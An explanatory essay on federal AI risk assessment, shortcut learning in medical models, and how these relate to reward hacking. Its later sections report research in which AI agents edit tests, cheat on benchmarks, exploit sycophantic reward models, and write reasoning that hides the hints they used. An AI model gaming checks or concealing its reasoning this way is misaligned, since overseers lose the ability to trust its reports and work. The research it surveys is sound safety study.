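Reviewers who only read the documentation would probably have missed that ink on harmless moles caused false alarms, unless the developers had recorded which of their 120,000 photographs contained ink. A test with 130 lesions showed the fault clearly, but someone first had to think of testing for ink. Monitoring would have been slow to detect it. If staff inked one harmless mole in ten, the hospital system would need confirmed diagnoses for about 750 harmless moles to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in false alarms, even if it knew the original false-alarm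 rate exactly.

Independent review could have prompted any of these checks, but it creates no new evidence by itself. The reviewer must identify "potential concerns or gaps", and the person accepting the risk must receive the comments, but Section 4(b) does not require anyone to resolve them before that person signs. The review also depends on having a suitable reviewer. *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (2025), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, lists a shortage of technical resources among the problems the Department of Veterans Affairs had reported in using AI.

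This second assessment looks better in hindsight than it would have been, since it is easy to choose the right test once someone has published the fault. Hindsight matters less for two of the models, because a well-informed reviewer could have found early warnings in Maguolo and Nanni's work on merged X-ray collections and in Bennett and colleagues' report of late sepsis alerts. A reviewer would find no such warnings in the literature for a new model that relies on a cue nobody has studied.

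### Uses that escape the assessment

An agency would not have to assess any of these models if it decided that they were not high-impact. A doctor makes the final decision in all three cases. Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but according to a footnote, AI can also be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the result.

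The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave its view of this test in August 2026. Its director, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, argued that an output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Kupor concluded that four kinds of hiring use are generally not high-impact:

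- drafting job announcements and related documents
- supporting officials who evaluate applicants
- checking files before a final offer
- analysing completed hiring in aggregate

The conclusion about evaluating applicants holds only if officials judge the application itself instead of approving the AI's summary of it. Kupor says the agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials in practice just approve the AI's outputs, or if no one can trace the scores to the agency's adopted rating plan and the applicant's own answers.

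That last condition is closer to a test for shortcuts than anything in section 4(b). An official who works out the score from the rating plan would notice if the AI had given extra credit for an irrelevant phrase in a résumé. Reading the AI's explanation would offer less protection, because it might cite relevant experience that had little effect on the score. But the AI saves less time when officials redo the scoring more thoroughly.

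Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the guidance generally positive in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). But Anex-Ries was concerned that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without counting as high-impact, and said the most striking example was AI that helps evaluate applicants.

Kupor's memo applies only to hiring, but a hospital could use similar reasoning for a sepsis alert, since a doctor examines the patient before treating. That reasoning would overlook patients with sepsis who trigger no alert, because a doctor who relied on the alerts would have no prompt to examine those patients. M-25-21 does recognise that risks can arise when an AI "silently declines to take an action".

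Similar tools can also end up in different categories. VA staff may use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that VA had not placed these tools under the minimum practices. VA had placed Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts clinical notes, under those practices, and staff were using the chat tools for much the same purpose. Of 135 prompts that employees had shared in one internal application, 79 were clinical. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility.

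VA OIG also found that there was no way to label or trace notes written with AI, which makes it hard to detect a pattern of errors. VA's Under Secretary for Health agreed with three recommendations, one of them only in principle. The three include a recommendation that VA evaluate the chat tools as high-impact.

Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies must still apply the practices where feasible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". During a pandemic, an agency might have used the exemption or a waiver for a COVID-19 classifier.

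### What agencies reported by the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to implement the practices or stop using high-impact AI that did not comply. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The VA had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, so the requirements no longer applied to them.

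The Department of Energy reclassified its use of Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at one laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system. These decisions may well be correct, but they removed the duty to test. NASA had not completed an independent review of its only high-impact use. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates.

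According to FedScoop, agencies vary substantially in how they disclose high-impact uses in OMB's 2025 inventory, a list of AI uses that agencies report each year. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's data, counts 215 high-impact uses among VA's 367 entries but only two among HHS's 447. The agencies' different work may explain part of this, since VA runs hospitals, but a gap this large suggests that they also apply the definition of high-impact differently.

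The same register lists 445 high-impact uses across the government. Agencies reported that pre-deployment testing was complete for 45 and in progress for 82, and gave no answer for 318. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires answers only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and many of the 445 are at an earlier stage, so the blanks do not show that agencies skipped the tests. MeriTalk reported that VA had deployed 138 of its 367 listed uses of all kinds, while 136 were in pre-deployment, 21 were pilots and 72 had been retired.

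A completed entry may still reveal little about a model. Agencies choose from a list to answer the questions on testing, impact assessment and independent review, so the same answer could describe a silent trial with local patients or a look at the vendor's accuracy figure. But they can use free text to describe possible impacts and the data used to train or evaluate the model.

The form's one question about a model's inputs covers the demographic variables the model explicitly uses. The answer would reveal the race coding in REACH VET, VA's model for finding veterans at high risk of suicide. It would not reveal that an image network can infer sex from an X-ray, or that a sepsis model receives antibiotic orders.

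Military Times found that some entries in VA's inventory give test results or other performance measures, while others give only basic descriptions. One of the more detailed entries describes a system that uses veterans' records to fill in forms about their exposure to toxic substances. VA reported that the system was 98.12% accurate, had filled in more than 181,000 forms and had saved an estimated 54,581 hours, or about 18 minutes per form.

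If the accuracy figure counts whole forms, about 3,400 contained an error. An overall rate cannot show whether those errors were spread evenly or concentrated among veterans with unusual records. If VA counts an answer as correct whenever the claims processor leaves it unchanged, the figure also partly measures how closely processors check the forms.

GAO officials told Military Times that oversight requires a paper trail an independent third party can follow. Agencies must document their impact assessments, but M-25-21 does not require them to publish the full documents.

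### Documents from vendors and regulators

Agencies that buy AI depend heavily on what the vendor discloses. OMB added rules on this for large language models in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04. Its main purpose is to ensure that models are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, agencies must request four things from vendors:

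- the acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, the system or its data (often called a model card), which may include training information, known risks and benchmark scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

Agencies may also request more detail, such as bias test results, accuracy scores on ambiguous questions, or descriptions of features that make a model cite its sources. None of the listed documents has to show which inputs an answer depends on. A vendor could supply a high score on a medical image benchmark without reporting how the model scored without the images.

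M-26-04 advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This protects trade secrets but rules out most methods that examine a network's internals. Agencies can still test a model by editing or removing its inputs. The memorandum would not have automatically covered the three models in the exercise, because none is a language model. Agencies decide whether to extend its requirements to other types of models.

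For medical devices, agencies can also cite Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance. A VA spokesperson said in Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) that a large share of the department's AI uses are FDA-cleared devices, which have undergone the same rigorous testing as those in other hospitals.

Clearance does not show that a device helps patients in practice, and Abulibdeh and colleagues could link very few cleared AI devices to registered prospective trials. This does not mean the other devices rely on shortcuts, since they may have passed sound tests on old records. But those tests may not reveal how a tool performs in a particular clinic, or whether it gives doctors information they do not already have. The skin lesion network was already an approved device in Europe when researchers discovered the effect of ink.

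### How much to require

Supporters of lean requirements argue that caution also has drawbacks. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, writes that an employee who tries AI in hiring risks accusations of misuse, while others in the agency get the benefits of faster hiring. Many people therefore do nothing without a clear policy. Federal hiring takes an average of 87 days, and applicants may take other jobs while they wait.

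Agencies reported 3,611 AI systems in the 2025 inventory, and studying each one in detail would take scarce experts' time for tools that pose little risk. M-25-21 calls for practices in proportion to the risk. Its general wording is useful because an X-ray classifier, a sepsis alert and a résumé screener need different tests, and OMB could not specify all of them in advance.

An agency that rejected every model with a shortcut might also block useful tools. In the Cleveland trial, version 1 of the sepsis model, combined with a message to a pharmacist, got patients antibiotics sooner. This supports measuring effects on patients, which neither a shortcut test nor an accuracy figure does.

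Critics argue that flexible rules work only where an agency has the staff to apply them well. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, expects agencies with fewer resources to struggle, including some whose tools most affect poor or marginalised people. Under the rules that M-25-21 replaced, the chief AI officer or an advisory board had to carry out the independent evaluation, but now any uninvolved reviewer inside the agency can do it. Langevin also considers the new grounds for waivers more permissive and the monitoring requirements less detailed. But compliance was already weak under earlier federal AI policies, and Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions they required.

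Congress has been concerned about results. U.S. Medicine reports that Miller-Meeks, who chairs a House subcommittee, cited a sepsis tool that generated alerts for 18% of hospital patients and missed 67% of sepsis cases. Those are the Michigan figures for version 1, which came from an ordinary test on local patients.

Restoring the earlier rules would not necessarily make agencies check for shortcuts. Langevin's comparison of the two memorandums lists intended use, risks and data quality among the earlier requirements for an impact assessment, but no check on which inputs a model's output depends on. OMB could add such a check only for high-impact uses. Agencies would list any inputs that exist only because someone already suspects the answer, then report how the model performs on cases where the most plausible shortcut and the correct answer disagree. For the skin lesion network, that would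 have meant photographing 107 harmless moles with ink beside them. Some agencies would probably answer with boilerplate, but a reviewer could at least see which cue they had tested and on how many cases.

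## How shortcut behaviour relates to reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a system earns a high score without doing what the score's designers wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes so that it earns more. In one well-known case, an agent meant to race a boat in a video game earned points by circling to collect bonuses instead of following the track.

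Some writers count shortcuts in medical models as reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) says that Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models "reward hacked" by recognising hospitals with high pneumonia rates. The review comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of risks from advanced AI. Shortcuts and reward hacks have a common cause but require different tests.

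### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which the agent receives in training. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward but lower the true one:

J_proxy(new policy) > J_proxy(old policy), but J_true(new policy) < J_true(old policy).

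J is the total reward that a policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. If the robot gets a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its score from zero to one but reduces the number of clean rooms from two to one. If it gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms it cleans can raise its score and reduce the number of clean rooms.

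That guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only on half of days, earns half a point and leaves half a clean room on average, while one that always cleans only the kitchen earns nothing but leaves one clean room. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

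This standard is very strict because it depends on whether a harmful change exists, not on whether training would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition based on the outcome of training. A policy trained on the proxy counts as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving.

The earlier X-ray marker example partly fits these definitions. Replacing the sign model with the marker model raises accuracy at the home hospital but lowers it at Hospital A. If home accuracy is the proxy and accuracy at Hospital A is the true goal, this is the pattern that Skalse and colleagues describe. The same replacement also raises accuracy at Hospital B, so it is not a hack there, although the marker model still relies on a shortcut. The choice of base policy also matters, because at Hospital A the marker model is worse than the sign model but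 no worse than guessing.

### Where the fault lies

In both shortcut behaviour and reward hacking, developers optimise a system against an imperfect measure and cannot detect the fault from a high score. But the measure is imperfect in different ways. When an X-ray model relies on markers in the images, the labels at its original hospital may all be correct. Testing the model at a hospital that uses markers differently can expose the shortcut, even with the same scoring method.

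The boat's scoring system itself was flawed because it gave points for circling. Running the boat on a new track under the same scoring system would not expose the problem, since circling could still earn the most points. The closest medical parallel is the algorithm that predicted health care costs instead of illness.

Unlike a classifier, which cannot add a marker to an X-ray, an agent can also change whatever determines its score. For example, an agent that writes software may be able to pass the task its developers are scoring by changing the tests that check its work.

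### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization falls between these two cases. It occurs when a model in new situations competently pursues an aim that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else.

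During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, just as shape and position had both separated the stars from the moons. The researchers also tried an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so it had not simply learned to look for the wall.

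*CoinRun* (2023), a replication, shows how a success rate can mislead. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The replication suggests that the trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate doesn't show that it often aimed for the coin.

More varied training levels greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. An agent that had to find a piece of cheese in a maze needed more variety, and kept using the top right corner as a guide until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area. Developers therefore cannot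 assume that a fixed share of counterexamples will be enough.

Like a classifier that relies on a shortcut, the CoinRun agent scores worse when the situation changes. Langosco and colleagues use this drop to distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward hacking. In the new situation, an agent with a misgeneralized goal does poorly on its training reward, whereas an agent that exploits a faulty reward does well on it.

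### How a shortcut in a reward model becomes a reward hack

A shortcut can also cause reward hacking directly. Developers cannot write a formula for a good chatbot answer, so they often collect pairs of answers, record which one people prefer, and train a reward model to predict the preference. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Like an X-ray classifier, the reward model learns from fixed data, so it can learn to rely on a cue such as length or agreement with the user. The chatbot can then learn to write longer answers or agree with the user more often to get a higher score.

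This second step creates its own distribution shift. Answers that agree with the user may usually be the better ones in the preference data. Training then pushes the chatbot towards agreement whether or not the user is right, which produces more of the answers that the reward model scores wrongly. By contrast, a classifier's reliance on radiographers' markers does not change how radiographers use them.

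*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) showed that a chatbot can learn a shortcut from its reward model. The study added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to preference data so that it correlated with correct answers, trained a reward model on the data, and then used that model to train a chatbot. Chatbots trained with reward models designed to ignore such correlations gave fewer sycophantic answers, meaning answers that agree with the user regardless of the facts. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) planted a similar cue and then changed how often it appeared with correct answers. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model picked the better answer 47% of the time, slightly less often than a random one (49%).

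Existing reward models have such weaknesses without anyone planting them. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight open reward models pairs consisting of a good answer and one altered to exploit a likely cue. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But one model preferred it in only 21.4% of pairs in the "hedge stripping" category, which tests whether reward models favour answers without expressions of uncertainty. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest.

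Penalising one cue may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model to exploit only length also increased its agreement, and training it to exploit only agreement also increased its length. The paper also warns against treating every preference for length as a fault, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. Removing the whole effect of length would therefore make the reward model less accurate.

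A case from 2026 shows the chain in a released product. Rogero summarises OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. The model trained against it mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used some of that model's outputs to train later models. The result was harmless and easy to notice, but users would have more trouble noticing the effect of a reward model that favoured confident wording.

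### How often recent models hack their tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses the same principle as testing a model on patients for whom a cue points to the wrong diagnosis. It takes programming tasks and changes the automatic tests so that no correct program can pass. Agents are instructed to follow the written specification, so any agent that passes must have violated it, for example by editing the tests or writing code that treats the tested inputs as special cases.

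The table shows how often GPT-5 passed. LiveCodeBench consists of short programming problems, and SWE-bench of faults in real software projects.

| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5's pass rate |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one expected result changed | 76% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 54% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests, with the option to stop and ask for a human | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one expected result changed | 2.9% |
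| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests, loose instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests, strict instructions | 1% |

GPT-5's rate of hacking tests varied with the instructions and the type of task, so no single figure from this table describes it. The strict instructions told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Compared with the loose instructions, they lowered the rate much more on short problems than on real software, where it fell only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

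The evaluation organisation METR tried different instructions in June 2025. According to Rogero, a model hacked the task in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the designer had probably intended. These rates are all multiples of five, so there may have been only about 20 runs per prompt, and the differences could easily be chance. But none of the requests came close to preventing the behaviour.

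An impossible task may also confuse an agent about what the user wants. Phan, Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this in *CheatBench*, released in September 2026. They gave agents difficult tasks that appeared solvable, made it clear that they expected honest work, and left a clue to forbidden material such as another candidate's answer. They counted trying to use this material as cheating, but not merely noticing the clue. The table gives the percentage of cases with a cheating attempt for five of the nine agents, in four of the ten categories. The overall figure is the average of all ten categories, one of which measures sycophancy on a different scale.

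| Agent | Mathematics | Knowledge work | Board games | Software | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 100 | 82 | 0 | 72 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

GPT-6 Sol cheated in every knowledge work case but in no software tasks, so a developer who tested only software tasks would have missed the cheating. The software a model runs in can also affect how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases in its maker's own software and 96.6% in a general-purpose alternative. These rates come from tests with planted temptations, so they do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Rogero cites an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that classed nearly 2% of real coding sessions as showing severe misconduct, such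 as flagrantly overstating success.

Other benchmarks give much lower figures. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the hacking rate ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning increased hacking in that family, but it is a single comparison. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to hack in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

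It is hard to say whether models hack more as they improve. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that confirmed violations on five benchmarks generally rose with successive releases before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. However, the agents did not all have the same access to the internet or to the code history, which can contain the answer. In *CheatBench*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models on matched tasks, partly because they found fewer of the clues. Rogero cites a benchmark of long programming tasks on which more capable models hacked less.

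### Whether learning to hack leads to other misbehaviour

A classifier that learns to read markers becomes unreliable only at its own task, but a language model that learns to hack its reward may change more widely. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a change in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about possible hacks, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training data, then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real programming tasks, where those hacks worked.

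After it learned to hack, the model also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming. Rogero's summary lists deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human preferences removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, largely stopped the misbehaviour from spreading beyond hacking. One possible explanation is that the model had learned to associate unauthorised hacking with being a bad actor in general.

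*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models and training tasks, because Anthropic's are private. When the instructions described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack under most training settings. But the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the most affected of these runs, the average rate across the misalignment tests was 6.4%. One model that learned about the hacks from invented documents reached 12.8%, mostly because it framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of runs of one scenario. In another setup, the largest model misbehaved significantly less after training.

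Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. Misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose as the model learned to hack and ended between 0.25 and 0.36 in five training runs. With inoculation prompting, the model still hacked but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

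They also tried to get the same protection by first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, but its scores after learning to hack were higher still, at 0.37 to 0.55. What it said about hacking therefore poorly predicted how further training would change it.

Reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment, but whether it does depends on the model and the training method. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. The model scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, although an internal feature that they link to misalignment became more active. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned several hacks and sometimes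 found new ones, but did not become broadly misaligned.

### Whether models report the cue they used

An X-ray classifier outputs only a score, so auditors have to infer which cue it used. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out the cue. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to make models exploit hints more often, and the written reasoning of those models acknowledged the hints less than 2% of the time.

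In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times across the text hints.

| Source of the suggested answer | Answers that switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% |
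| Data attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader's answer key | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, 69.7% of the switched answers came with an acknowledgement, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference.

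The definition affects the figures. For those in the table, another model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which only required certain key phrases, gave 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% in the table. Models therefore usually mentioned the professor, but often did not give the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

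*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint that gives a professor's opinion might prompt the model to reconsider an option and find a genuine argument for it. The hints also state the answer, so a model can use them without any reasoning. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes tests with clues that models could use only by reasoning about them. In those tests, the written reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect that the model had used the clue.

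Monitoring a model's reasoning may work better for elaborate hacks than for simple cues. Rogero reports that in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models gave an explicit rationale in their reasoning for 72% of hacks. Using a cue like the style of an X-ray marker needs no reasoning, so a model that reads images could probably do so without mentioning it.

A model's stated intentions can also differ from its actions. In one *CheatBench* case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step. During training, Golechha and colleagues saw a model reason honestly through a problem and then submit a hack that its reasoning had never mentioned.

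A model's written reasoning can therefore suggest cues to investigate, as a saliency map can, but it cannot show that the model ignored a cue. Federal impact assessments leave out which inputs an output depends on. To find out, an agency would still need to change or remove inputs and check whether the output changes. The hint studies rely on the same method, since the researchers knew that a hint had mattered only because adding it changed the answer.

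### Whether the comparison attributes aims to classifiers

One objection to comparing shortcut behaviour with reward hacking is that simple classifiers have no aims. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, was a weighted sum and could not try to obtain a better score. Calling its behaviour "hacking" could also draw attention away from the people who chose the inputs and the label.

However, the formal definition of reward hacking does not depend on aims. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean running a search, such as stochastic gradient descent, that tends to move towards policies with a higher proxy reward. When developers train a classifier, the training procedure runs this search, and the classifier is the result.

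Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour. They test whether the pursuit of some reward predicts a system's actions better than a fixed rule for responding to each situation. In a small grid world, a policy that kept going to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed by this test, compared with 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The test doesn't measure whether a system has wants or experiences, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in complex environments.

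The objection is still right about what to expect from each kind of system. If a hospital crops the markers out of its X-rays, a trained classifier does not search for a replacement, although retraining may produce a new shortcut. But Rogero describes cases in which developers blocked one route to an answer and agents tried others during the same task. A hospital can test a fixed classifier for a specific cue and rely on the result until the model or the link between the cue and the disease changes. Agent developers also have to watch for routes that nobody thought to test.
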